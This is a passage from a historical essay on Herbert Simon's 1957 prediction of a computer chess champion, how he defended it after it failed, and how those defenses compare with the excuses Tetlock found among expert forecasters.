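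In *The Machine Age*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig (2011) treats the chess prediction more like a target. He lists it with President Kennedy's promise to land a man on the moon within the decade and President Nixon's war on cancer, and calls all of them "bold efforts". But Kennedy and Nixon could ask Congress for money, and Nixon pledged a "total national commitment". Simon's prediction didn't commit anyone to the work, and even his own group did not build a strong chess player afterward.

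The talk was still partly an advertisement. Simon was telling operations researchers that a method he had helped invent would soon handle the executive decisions that their own methods could not. But a forecast works as an advertisement only if people believe it, so Simon could not have excused the date by saying he included it to excite them, and Berliner doesn't report that he did. More likely, Simon sincerely expected a computer chess champion within ten years and thought of the galvanizing effect later.

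### Whether the prediction brought people into computer chess

If the prediction galvanized computer chess, some people should have taken up the subject because of it. Simon can't credit the prediction with the chess work he mentioned in the talk, since that was already under way at other research centers. Two people who worked on chess at Carnegie in the years that followed left accounts of how they started.

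George Baylor recalls beating Simon in some games before Simon hired him, and Simon telling him that Baylor's "program" was better. Berliner had known of the prediction for years, but it was Greenblatt's work that encouraged him to try writing a program, in his spare time at IBM. When he mentioned this to Simon at a meeting in 1967 and said he did not plan to stay at IBM much longer, Simon quickly suggested that he visit Carnegie Mellon.

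In both cases Simon did the recruiting in person, with great success in Berliner's case. Berliner built Hitech at Carnegie Mellon, and Deep Thought also came from there. Simon can take some credit for the champion he predicted, because he helped make his university a place where people built chess machines. But neither account suggests that the prediction attracted the recruits. Its strongest effect may have been on Simon, who, according to Berliner, "vehemently rooted for computers ever after".

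Beating the world champion did become a goal that united the field for decades. Monty Newborn and his colleagues organized a tournament for programs every year and a world championship every third year until Kasparov's matches with Deep Blue. In his interview with the Computer History Museum, Newborn called Kasparov's defeat "the end of the experiment". When asked how early beating the champion had been the goal, he began with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had wondered whether a program could play "reasonable" chess. Programmers would surely have wanted to beat the best human player even if Simon had not predicted it.

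The evidence from psychology is more direct, because Simon did use a forecast to recruit people there. Most of the younger psychologists in his department resisted his "wave of the future", and he recalled in his letter to Gigerenzer and Goldstein that they "felt pushed". A confident forecast can put people off, especially when it comes from senior colleagues who want them to act on it.

This defense also fits badly with another that Simon gave. He told Berliner that such predictions galvanized the field, but he told Coles and Stewart that too few people had worked on computer chess. Both statements can be true if the chess prediction attracted some people but not enough. But if it had attracted half of the 20 or so chess programmers who are easy to name from those ten years, that would be an average of one person a year.

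Simon may have meant artificial intelligence as a whole when he spoke of the field. Optimism did play a part in founding laboratories. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that when John McCarthy set up Stanford's laboratory in 1963, it seemed plausible to aim for full machine intelligence within ten years. But this optimism was common and did not depend on a ten-year deadline. In 1961 Marvin Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Students could have found that prediction just as exciting, and it could not have been proved wrong by 1967.

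A rush into computer chess probably would not have served Simon's "important goals" either. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand "the core of human intellectual behavior". The race for the championship did little for that project, because Simon's prediction had defined success as winning and programmers used the methods that won. In the 1983 talk that Staples reported, Simon himself said that the chess programs on the market "demonstrably do not play chess like human beings".

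Even if a dated prediction recruits no one, people can learn from its failure. The chess prediction was clear enough to fail, and its failure was evidence that selective search was harder to get right, and speed more important, than Simon had believed. He drew much the same lesson in 1996. But people can learn this way only if they admit the failure, and Simon more often argued that the miss had been small.

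### Whether missed promises cost the field trust

Richard Korf thought that early promises, including the one about chess, had tainted the name of artificial intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a friend who had Simon over for sherry almost every week in the 1970s, similarly writes in her memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019) that when critics accused the field of failed promises, they might have been thinking of Simon's forecasts. She was not entirely convinced by the explanation of the 1957 predictions that he gave her for *Machines Who Think*, and she asks, "What impelled him to such farfetched stuff?"

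Bellman had noticed in 1958 that optimism benefits forecasters. His letter about Simon and Newell's article opens with a mock "Principle of Optimism" for people who want to be prophets with honor in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." An optimistic forecast brings the forecaster attention immediately, but if it fails, the disappointment comes years later and affects everyone in the field.

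It is harder to show that Simon's forecasts cost anyone money. After a critical report in 1966, the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 James Lighthill, in his report for the British government, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, called progress in translation and speech recognition "very disappointing", and the government then ended support for artificial intelligence at all but two universities. American military funding fell at about the same time. But none of Simon's four predictions concerned translation or speech, and historians disagree about how bad these years were. Muehlhauser cites Nils Nilsson, who calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Nilsson also attributes some of the earlier trouble to a law that steered military money away from basic research.

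Muehlhauser finds a clearer effect on what researchers were willing to predict. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from earlier failed forecasts. This made the field less confident, though probably more accurate.

The evidence that the predictions did harm is a little better than the evidence that they helped. Korf and McCorduck both connect the field's poor reputation with forecasts like Simon's, while no chess programmer seems to have named Simon's prediction as a reason for starting. But Korf and McCorduck give only their impressions, and neither cites a grant or a student that the field lost.

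Simon mostly answered complaints about broken promises by saying he had not broken any. He told Stewart that three of the predictions had come true on time, and he made the same argument in his email to Rapaport. In his autobiography he wrote more about his critics. His defense does not answer the complaint about trust, which depends on what people think they were promised. An official who remembers hearing that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 will be warier of the next forecast, even if Simon has a good explanation for the delay.

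### Whether the miss changed Simon's forecasting

If Simon really considered his predictions highly successful, he had no reason to forecast differently afterward. His later forecasts are therefore a check on what he told Rapaport.

Simon made a bolder prediction in 1960, long before the first four were due. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in his book *The Shape of Automation*. Because he kept the words "within twenty years", a reader could easily have taken the deadline to be 1985 instead of 1980.

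Muehlhauser argues that the forecast is less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep many jobs through comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clear two fallen trees, while a worker can process ten invoices or clear one tree. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 50 invoices for each tree it clears, while the worker gives up only ten. So as long as machines are scarce, it makes sense for the worker to clear trees. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of nonroutine problem-solving, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact.

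Muehlhauser thinks Simon's point about comparative advantage makes it unclear whether he was predicting anything like human-level intelligence, but that seems too generous to Simon. Comparative advantage determines which jobs people do and doesn't limit what machines can do. Simon treated these as separate questions, and he wrote that machines would be able to do "any work". This was a minority view by 1972, when a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found that only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years.

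Simon seems to have left no direct comment on how this forecast turned out. The nearest thing is his 1983 talk to a Carnegie Mellon business club in New York, three years after the original deadline. He said that looking around a room and seeing that there were people in it was still at or beyond the frontier of robotics. He added that robots needed more flexible limbs that were strong for their weight, so that they did not break every egg they picked up. He advised anyone worried about large numbers of robots, "don't hold your breath".

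Simon thought the whole picture had been "oversold a little bit" for the short run, though not necessarily for the long run. He did not say who had oversold it, and Staples does not report him mentioning Simon's own promise that machines would do any work by 1980. His caution applied mainly to robots, since he expected computers to spread much faster in office and executive work.

One part of Simon's 1960 forecast had held up well. He had put earth-moving on his list of human jobs, and 23 years later he told the club that a big lesson of the field's history was that a college professor is much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator. He had been right about which work would be harder to automate, though wrong about when machines could do it.

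In October 2000, four months before his death, Simon discussed forecasting in an interview with Byron Spice of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, reprinted in the blog post *Machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work* (2016). Spice reminded him of the chess prediction and asked when a computer would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. "I'm pausing to think if that's already happened," Simon said. He described BACON, a program that had taken seconds to find Kepler's third law of planetary motion from the distances and orbital periods of five planets. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the programmers knew that those two columns of numbers held a law and gave BACON nothing else. When Spice asked whether a computer could someday deserve a Nobel, Simon saw "no deep reason why not", but he gave no date.

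Later in the interview he said that he was "less interested in questions of forecasting" than in the decisions that would lead people to use technology well. He went further on 19 October, in his talk at a Carnegie Mellon symposium on computers and the world of 2050. He told the audience that the future would include them, and so "our task isn't to predict it. It is to design it." *A quote from Herb Simon* (Farber, 2003) quotes a milder version, from an unnamed occasion, in which Simon asks people to look ahead "not just as forecasters but as actors".

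This keeps the most persuasive part of the usefulness defense, the idea that people can help bring about the future they describe, and drops the need to predict it. It also suggests that if Simon had spoken to the operations researchers as a designer in 1957, he would have had to say what a champion program needed and who was going to build it.

| Year | Forecast | Date given | Conditions or exceptions stated |
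|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The four predictions | 1967 | Chess rules that bar computers |
| 1960 | Machines able to do any work | 1980 | None |
| 1983 | Large numbers of robots | None | Better pattern recognition and more flexible limbs |
| 1994 | Computer chess champion | 1997 | None |
| 2000 | Nobel-worthy discovery by a computer | None | None |

Simon's forecasts became more cautious, at least in the few that survive. The early ones set firm dates, but in 1983 he named the problems that engineers had to solve first and left the date open. The one later date, for chess, was only about three years away when he gave it. He told Rapaport in 1998 that he would make the predictions again if he were in the equivalent position. Two years later he was in a very similar position, with a new kind of program to be proud of, but when Spice asked him directly for a date, he did not give one.

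## What the autobiography says, and where Newell stood

Simon's best chance to explain the predictions was his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991). Chapter 14 covers his group's research from 1956 to 1978, a period that includes both the Pittsburgh talk and the end of the ten years, but he mentions neither there.

The chapter's section on chess was an obvious place for him to do so. In it, he assigns the strongest chess programs to artificial intelligence and his own chess research to the study of the mind. A reader unaware of the 1957 talk would not guess that he had once expected research like his to produce a chess champion.

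### What Simon knew in November 1957

The book is still valuable evidence about the predictions, because Simon dates his group's work closely. In the weeks before the talk the work was going very well:

- **9 September 1957:** Simon wrote to Bertrand Russell about the Logic Theorist's short proof of theorem 2.85, which the machine had found in under five minutes.
- **21 September:** Russell replied that he was delighted by "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me".
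- **End of October:** The group had a flow diagram for the General Problem Solver. A few days later it sketched a way for the program to plan.
- **14 November:** Simon gave the talk.
- **End of 1957:** The group went back to its chess program, which had been "nearly dormant since 1955".

When Simon predicted that a computer would become chess champion, his own chess project had been stalled for about two years and the General Problem Solver existed only on paper.

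He also had a reason to think chess would be harder than logic. On 3 January 1956 he wrote to Adriaan de Groot, the Dutch psychologist who studied chess players, to explain why the group had switched subjects. Simon wrote that chess relied too much on unconscious work by the eye and the parts of the nervous system closest to it. He and Newell had found this perceptual side of thinking the hardest to simulate, so they chose a subject that was "less 'visual' in its content". Less than two years later, he gave his predictions for chess and mathematics the same ten-year deadline.

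In chapter 14, Simon writes that his later studies of chess perception solved many of the problems that had driven his group from chess to logic in 1955. He published the first of these studies, with Michael Barenfeld, in 1969, and the best known, with Bill Chase, in 1973. So by his own account, problems he knew about before the talk were still unsolved when the ten years ran out. This explains the missed date at least as well as the shortage of effort he usually blamed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since nobody built a champion program in the human style after 1973 either.

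Simon writes that in 1955 the group judged RAND's JOHNNIAC, with 4,096 words of fast memory and a drum that held about 10,000 more, to be big and fast enough for a chess program. He also acknowledges that "nothing larger or faster existed."

### The book's evidence on psychology and mathematics

Three years after the book appeared, Simon told Stewart that every prediction except the one about chess had come true within ten years. That claim is hard to believe, given his own history of psychology.

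Simon writes that psychologists were "not unduly eager" to adopt the new approach, and that after a summer seminar at RAND in 1958 most of them showed "cautious interest". In his chapter on controversies he dates the "great success" of the revolution to the 1970s. He also describes two kinds of research that were both called information-processing psychology. His own group wrote programs and compared them with people thinking aloud. The other kind grew out of laboratory studies of attention, perception and short-term memory, and its followers were "not particularly committed, or committed at all" to computer simulation. Simon thought this second kind helped explain why his experiments caught on much faster than his computer models. EPAM, his theory of verbal learning, was still neglected in 1991.

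Simon adds that Stephen Kleene, the editor of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, rejected the paper because it contained no new result. Kleene considered the methods of *Principia* out of date, so proving a theorem with them was no longer an accomplishment. Simon plainly thought Russell had shown better judgment, but Kleene's objection applies equally to any claim that this proof fulfilled the prediction about mathematics.

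### Why people objected, in Simon's view

In chapter 17, "On Being Argumentative", Simon discusses the people who attacked his work. He compares himself and Newell with Darwin, who argued that people and monkeys have common ancestors, and with Galileo, who argued that the Earth spins. The comparison is modest in context, because Simon is discussing how to answer an argument that many people find decisive: computers are machines, machines cannot think, so computers cannot think. The argument persuades because most readers already accept both premises. Replying that human beings are biological machines too won't persuade anyone who doubts it. People who argue that machines think therefore have to establish their premises as well as their conclusion, as Darwin and Galileo did.

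That is a fair complaint about debates over whether machines can think, but it does not help defend the chess prediction, because everyone in Simon's audience understood what a chess champion was and when the ten years would end.

Elsewhere in the book he does speculate about motives. Turkle quotes his remark that people who object to his "characterizing man as simple" want to "retain a deep mystery at his core". Simon illustrated what he meant by "simple" for Stewart with an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks complicated only because the ant keeps meeting dunes and twigs on its way home. Simon believed that human thought was similar, with most of the complexity in the surroundings and in what people have stored in memory.

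He set out his view of the critics most fully in a letter of 21 May 1977 to his daughter Barbara, which he reprints in chapter 17. She had asked about Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had written a book against artificial intelligence. Simon answered by separating three sets of questions:

1. What has artificial intelligence achieved, and what will it achieve?
2. What do those achievements mean for society?
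3. How do people feel about intelligent machines?

Simon regarded the first two as matters of fact and the third as a matter of emotion and value. He wrote that it would be nice to settle the facts separately, but that the subject had aroused fear, anxiety and anger since the 1950s. He listed Mortimer Taube, Richard Bellman, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Weizenbaum as the attackers who had drawn the most attention. He had generally not answered them, because for people like Dreyfus and Weizenbaum these were "essentially religious issues".

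Simon had some grounds for this. He thought Weizenbaum's book wavered between saying that the claims for artificial intelligence were exaggerated, that they might come true and be dangerous, and that it was immoral to try to achieve them. If that summary is accurate, no evidence about progress could have satisfied Weizenbaum, because good results would have alarmed him and poor ones would have supported his view that the claims were exaggerated.

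But by Simon's own division, the four predictions belong to the first set of questions. Whether a computer was world champion in 1967 is a matter of fact, and a critic who is afraid can still be right about it. The charge of fear also does not fit all the critics, since at least three of them were not trying to keep a mystery at the core of man. Bellman, who called the predictions irresponsible, went on to publish on optimal play in chess. Hans Berliner, who thought the chess prediction unscientific, built one of the strongest chess machines of the 1980s. McCorduck sided with Simon in his public debates with opponents of the field but did not find his explanation of the predictions entirely convincing.

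### Answering critics with programs

Simon writes that he and Newell spent little time replying to opponents and preferred "propaganda of the deed", by which he meant building programs and running experiments. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser asserted that computers could not respond to emotions or pursue several goals at once. Simon responded in 1967 by publishing a model of how motives and emotions might control thinking.

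His work with Barenfeld began the same way. Two Soviet psychologists had claimed that a computer could not take in a chess position as a whole, as masters seem to do. He told Stewart that their program followed a simple rule. It started with the biggest piece near the center of the board, found another piece that the first one attacked or defended, and repeated the process from there. It soon covered all the important squares and ignored the rest, much as grandmasters' eyes do in their first five seconds.

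Simon seems to have treated the argument over his dates as part of the argument over what machines could ever do. A working program refutes the claim that no computer can do a task, but if it arrives after the predicted date, the prediction was still wrong about the timing.

In her review, Turkle wrote that Simon "barely acknowledges the four decades of controversy" and dismisses most of it as romantic resistance. This is slightly unfair to the book, since he gives a chapter to his quarrels and names his main opponents. He could also take criticism seriously in other fields. When the economist Edward Mason objected that Simon's theory of the firm had little relevance to economics, Simon says he responded by broadening his attack to include the evidence for the standard theory. But Turkle is right that he usually explained why critics of artificial intelligence objected to it rather than answering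 their objections.

She thought he meant his large claims literally and was not exaggerating for effect. In her view, he saw his job as announcing a scientific revolution and left the caveats to others. This fits the talk itself, where he presented the predictions as beliefs. It also suggests why he wrote so little about their failure, since he would have left that to others too.

### The "myth" of a disappointing record

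Simon answered his critics more sharply in 1994. When Stewart suggested that artificial intelligence had a disappointing record, Simon called this "a myth that Mr. Dreyfus began promulgating back in the Seventies". According to the myth, an early burst of activity gave way to a long disappointment. Simon replied that measuring the amount of published research would show steady progress for 35 years. He added that other sciences also advance unevenly. Physics, he said, had great years in 1900, 1905, 1913 and 1925, with "mostly confusion in between", and Niels Bohr was deeply frustrated around 1920.

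Dreyfus began earlier than Simon remembered. He was already alleging stagnation in his 1965 paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, two years before the predictions fell due. Simon could reasonably have asked him to wait then, but by the 1970s the ten years had passed, and the disappointment, at least about chess, was real.

The number of publications is also weak evidence of progress. It shows how many people are working and how much they write, but a field can publish steadily whether or not it is moving toward its goal. Publication counts therefore don't answer the objection that Simon attributed to Bellman in the interview, that researchers climbing a tree can report great progress toward the moon. Simon's examples from physics also support this point, because physicists remember 1905 for what Einstein discovered, not for the number of articles published that year.

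Simon was right that the overall record was better than Dreyfus allowed. By 1994 chess programs had beaten grandmasters, a great deal of progress since the program that lost to a ten-year-old. That was a good answer to the charge of stagnation. But Stewart then asked about the field's rosy predictions, and the field could progress steadily and still miss every predicted date.

### Papert's defense of 1968

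Simon's most energetic defender was Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT who worked on artificial intelligence. Papert (1968) attacked Dreyfus at length in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. The memo is dated January 1968, the month the ten years ended if counted from the predictions' publication.

Dreyfus's main charge was that Simon had hidden the difficulties that followed his optimism about chess, and had given the impression in an October 1962 article that "the chess prediction is almost realized". Papert noted that Dreyfus did not directly blame Simon for the optimism itself. He replied that the article was about people, not computers. Simon had tested whether people could find checkmating combinations by following a set of rules, which he called a program by analogy. The rules worked on positions from chess books, and Papert thought this gave some support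 to the theory behind Simon's optimism, but he added that confirming the theory was "a very far cry from making a champion chess machine".

He also pointed to an article by Newell, Shaw and Simon dated February 1963, only four months after the first. They remained optimistic but called the standard of machine chess "mediocre". Papert thought nothing could better disillusion anyone who imagined programs were halfway to the world championship.

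This is a good defense of Simon's honesty, but it makes his ten-year deadline look worse. By early 1963, more than half of the ten years had passed, and Simon and his colleagues were telling readers that chess programs played poorly. They could have moved the deadline then, while a revision would still have helped anyone relying on the prediction.

Papert's discussion of the mathematics prediction is awkward for Simon's later claims. Dreyfus had complained about exaggerated praise for a computer proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The very short proof compares a triangle ABC, whose equal sides are AB and AC, with its own mirror image, ACB. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. According to Papert, the proof came from rules that Marvin Minsky had proposed in 1956, which people worked through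 by hand before anyone had written a program.

Papert insisted that no leader in the field had oversold such results. The best example he could offer instead was a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems with a skill "some high school students could justly envy". If Simon's friends had believed that a computer had already proved an important new theorem, this was the place to mention it. Papert did not, and Simon's statement that the prediction came true on time came 26 years later.

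Papert's best argument was that even if existing machines had failed at some task, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Deep Blue, about 20 million times as fast as Mac Hack, later proved him right. The argument refutes Dreyfus's claim that the limit was near, but it doesn't support a forecast that allowed only ten years for capacity to grow.

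### Newell's position

Newell shared responsibility for the predictions, since he put his name to the printed talk, but the order of the names shows that it was Simon's lecture. In *Models of My Life* Simon explains that he and Newell nearly always signed joint papers alphabetically, so that nobody would take Newell, who was eleven years younger and officially a graduate student, for his assistant. He mentions one kind of exception, "a few invited lectures I gave, not reporting new research". *Heuristic Problem Solving* appeared under "Simon and Newell", so it was presumably one of these.

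Newell also helped defend the talk. Despite their policy of seldom answering critics, he and Simon replied to Bellman's letter in the same journal within months. In the passage of the reply that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Newell and Simon defend only the broader statement that machines already think, learn and create, not any of the four dates.

In their next important joint statement, a 1963 article, Newell, Shaw and Simon called machine chess mediocre. They qualified the optimism of 1957 but did not withdraw the forecast, and Newell was as responsible for the article as Simon was.

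Newell had never treated winning as the main purpose of chess programming. In a 1955 paper, which Simon quotes, he described his planned chess machine as a way to learn what kinds of computers and programs "are necessary to handle ultracomplicated problems". He could learn that even from a program that lost. He signed the prediction two years later, so this aim should not be read as doubt about it.

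Newell shared Simon's long-range confidence. In the mid-1970s he told McCorduck, without giving a date, that machines would keep getting smarter and that there would not be much left for people to do. On a flight in 1977 he retold McCorduck Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must choose between two doors and the reader never learns what is behind the one he opens. Newell took it to show that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of a complex process, even a fully determined one. He was thinking of computer programs, but someone who held that view would have had good reason to be wary of ten-year forecasts.

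Newell's later opinion of the dates remains uncertain. The most likely places to find it are his historical essays, his oral history and the interviews he gave McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*. McCorduck's memoir does not settle the matter. She attributes the four predictions to Simon.

On the evidence so far, Newell defended the talk in 1958, contributed to a sober account of chess programs in 1963, and then left the subject to Simon. None of the later defenses can be credited to Newell. In 1991 Simon spoke to Boxer of "my prediction". Newell died the next year, before the *Omni* interview. In his 1998 email to Rapaport, Simon wrote of "our (four) predictions", but he used "I" when he judged them.

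## How Simon's defenses compare with those of other forecasters

Simon's explanations were fairly ordinary. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years, and those who turned out to be wrong gave him much the same explanations. He called these belief-system defenses because they let a forecaster keep a theory after a forecast based on it has failed. Tetlock described them in two papers (1998 and 1999) and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

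### Who Tetlock asked and what he measured

For the book, Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A typical participant had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience, Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment*. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. The Journal of Accountancy gives a total of 82,361 questions, but that is probably the number of ratings, which would mean about 27,500 questions.

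Tetlock's experts barely did better than someone who rated all three outcomes equally likely, although they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how poor this result was. Overconfidence was a clearer failing. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* that experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. In one of the questions, Tetlock asked specialists in 1988 whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993.

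To find out whether the experts learned from their mistakes, Tetlock also asked for three numbers in advance:

1. How likely is it that your own view of the forces at work is correct?
2. How likely is the outcome if your view is correct?
3. How likely is the outcome if the main rival view is correct?

After the event, Tetlock asked each expert the first question again. He could then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate from the three early answers what probability the expert should now give, and compare it with the expert's new answer.

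How far the experts revised their beliefs depended on how they thought. Tetlock used two labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain a great deal with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when their forecasts failed, foxes made 59% of the change that Bayes' theorem required and hedgehogs made 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. When their forecasts succeeded, foxes made 60% of the required change and hedgehogs 80%.

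### How far the miss of 1967 should have lowered Simon's confidence

Simon never gave Tetlock's three numbers, so any calculation for him has to use invented ones. Suppose that in 1957 he gave a probability of 0.8 to his theory that selective search, the method people use, would soon produce the best chess player. If the theory was true, the chance of having no computer champion by the end of 1967 was 0.2. If it was false, the chance was 0.9. Bayes' theorem then gives his belief in the theory after the miss:

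(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 0.47

He should have gone from fairly confident to slightly doubtful. If a computer had become champion in time, the same calculation would have raised his belief to 0.64 / 0.66, or about 0.97.

The next table shows where a fox and a hedgehog would end up if they started with these numbers and made the average share of the required change.

| | Before | After a miss | After a success |
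|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Average fox | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Average hedgehog | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

On these numbers, the chance of a miss is 34% and the chance of a success is 66%. Weighted by those chances, the fox's later belief averages 0.80, the same as at the start, and the hedgehog's averages 0.87. So before any evidence comes in, a hedgehog can expect to end up more confident, because hedgehogs learn more from successes than from failures.

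A forecaster can also avoid the fall to 0.47 by changing one of the inputs. Suppose Simon had decided in 1968 that the chance of a miss had been 0.9 even if his theory was true, because so few people worked on computer chess. The calculation becomes 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8, so the miss does not change his belief.

That change would be legitimate if the 0.9 had been part of his thinking from the start. Suppose he had given a rush into computer chess a probability of 7/8, and had thought that, if his theory was true, the chance of a miss was 0.1 with a rush and 0.9 without one. The overall chance of a miss would be 7/8 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2, the figure he began with. Once it was clear that no rush had come, the correct number would be 0.9. Simon would have been wrong about what researchers would do but could have kept most of his confidence in the theory.

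Simon would still have lost a little confidence in his theory, because a lack of effort makes a computer chess champion less likely under the rival theory too. If the probability of a missed prediction under the rival theory rises from 0.9 to 0.98, Simon's belief in his own theory ends at 0.79.

Two checks help to separate a legitimate change from an excuse. The first is whether anyone can show that the condition failed without using the failed forecast as evidence. Simon passes this check, since few people worked on computer chess in those years. The second is whether the forecaster would have applied the same reasoning to a success. If the chance of a miss was 0.9 under both theories, the chance of a champion was 0.1 under both, and its arrival in 1967 would not have been evidence for one theory over the other. It is hard to believe that Simon would have seen it that way.

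Forecasters are safest when they publish a forecast's conditions along with it. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war on a scale not seen since 1945. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* points out that this forecast, which many people count as a failure, was conditional, and that Mearsheimer said so in his first footnote. He assumed that American and Soviet forces would leave the continent, but the American forces stayed. Because he stated the condition at the time, critics can't say that he invented it afterward, though they can still say that it was an unlikely one to choose.

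Simon had another good reason not to lower his confidence too far. His theory was that people think by selective search and that programs built on the same principle would soon beat them. The missed date is strong evidence against the claim about machines but has little bearing on the claim about people, for which Simon had experimental evidence, including his work with Chase on how chess players remember positions. He could reasonably have given up only the claim about machines. He came close to doing so in 1996, when he admitted that he had not foreseen what brute force could do.

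### The seven defenses

Tetlock did not assume that every defense was a bad one. The publisher's summary of his chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) lists their rationality as one of the main issues to examine. His book distinguishes seven:

| Defense | What the forecaster claims |
|---|---|
| Unmet conditions | The forecast depended on something that did not happen, so the outcome was not a fair test of it |
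| Outside shock | An unlikely event from outside the theory upset the forecast |
| Almost right | The predicted event very nearly happened |
| Off on timing | The event is still coming, or came later |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can forecast this kind of thing |
| The right mistake | An error in this direction was better than an error in the other |
| Bad luck | The odds were sound, and the less likely outcome came up |

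Simon used two of these defenses almost exactly. When he complained that the "huge increase in effort" had not happened, he was claiming that the conditions for his predictions had not been met. When he said "Only the time frame was a bit short", he was claiming that he had been wrong about timing. On the WNYC Studios radio program *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said the timing defense is typically "it will happen soon". Simon took that position in both 1991 and 1994.

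Simon's claim that the predictions "galvanized the field" resembles the "right mistake" defense. Tetlock's example of that defense on the radio was someone who wrongly said that a country had weapons of mass destruction and then argued that it was better to overestimate them than to underestimate them. That argument compares the harm done by two errors, whereas Simon claimed a benefit from having made the forecast at all and did not say that predicting too late a date would have done any harm. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs had an excuse closer to Simon's, since LeCompte relates that they could say they spoke to influence events and not to be accurate. Tetlock found no link between this motive and accuracy.

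It is debatable whether Simon ever claimed to have been almost right in Tetlock's sense, which means saying that history nearly took the predicted course. Caplan's example is the experts who had expected Soviet communism to survive and later said that the coup against Gorbachev could have saved it. No computer came near the world championship in 1967, and Simon never said that one had. Dreyfus accused him of suggesting in 1962 that it was about to happen, which Papert denied. When Simon called a factor of three a rather small error, he was playing down the size of the miss, not claiming that the prediction had nearly come true. But Stewart describes him as the sort of chess player who loses a game and tells his opponent the next day that he would have won but for a single move.

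Simon used none of the other three defenses in his known statements. He did not blame a war, budget cut or other shock. He did not plead bad luck, which would have been difficult because he had given no odds. Nor did he say that the future of computing was unpredictable. In 1998 he made nearly the opposite claim, still calling the predictions a highly successful piece of futurology. Newell came closer to the unpredictability defense in 1977, when he remarked that nobody can foresee the outcome of a complex process, but he was not using the remark to excuse the predictions.

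In all seven of Tetlock's defenses, the forecaster accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the forecast did not come true on time. Simon denied this for his predictions about music, mathematics and psychology. Tetlock treated such denials separately, as disputes over the facts. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs and foxes raised them about equally often, so allowing for them did not help the hedgehogs catch up. Tetlock also found that experts tended to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been. Simon's 1994 versions of his predictions fit that finding for music and mathematics, but not for psychology.

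Two more of Simon's defenses don't fit any of Tetlock's seven. According to Coles, Simon switched in the 1960s from counting calendar years to counting years of effort. In his autobiography, he attributed his critics' objections to their feelings about machines, which defends Simon himself more than his predictions.

LeCompte mentions that Tetlock's hedgehogs also claimed near misses for themselves but did not allow their rivals to do the same. It would be worth checking whether Simon did this too, but the only hint of it is one joke in an interview, which is weak evidence. Simon told Stewart that Dreyfus had seemed pleased when a ten-year-old beat the early chess program, and added that Greenblatt's machine beat Dreyfus shortly afterward. He plainly enjoyed that result and did not mention any extenuating circumstances for Dreyfus.

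### David Levy's bet

People who bet on a forecast have to settle most of these questions beforehand. Levy made his ten-year bet with John McCarthy in August 1968, at a cocktail party during an artificial intelligence conference in Edinburgh. As Levy tells it in Levy and Newborn (1982), *The Levy Bet*, he was the Scottish chess champion and had just beaten McCarthy in a friendly game. He offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, and McCarthy and the host, Donald Michie, each took half.

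Sources differ on who else was involved. A photograph caption, the Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*, mentions only McCarthy. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page says that Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, of the University of California, Davis, joined later and that the stake more than doubled. Levy settled the matter in a February 1979 letter to a computer chess newsletter, reprinted on the wiki, in which he named "the four people with whom I made the bet" as McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki. The final total is less certain. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives £1,000, while others say £1,250, which fits better with a stake that more than doubled.

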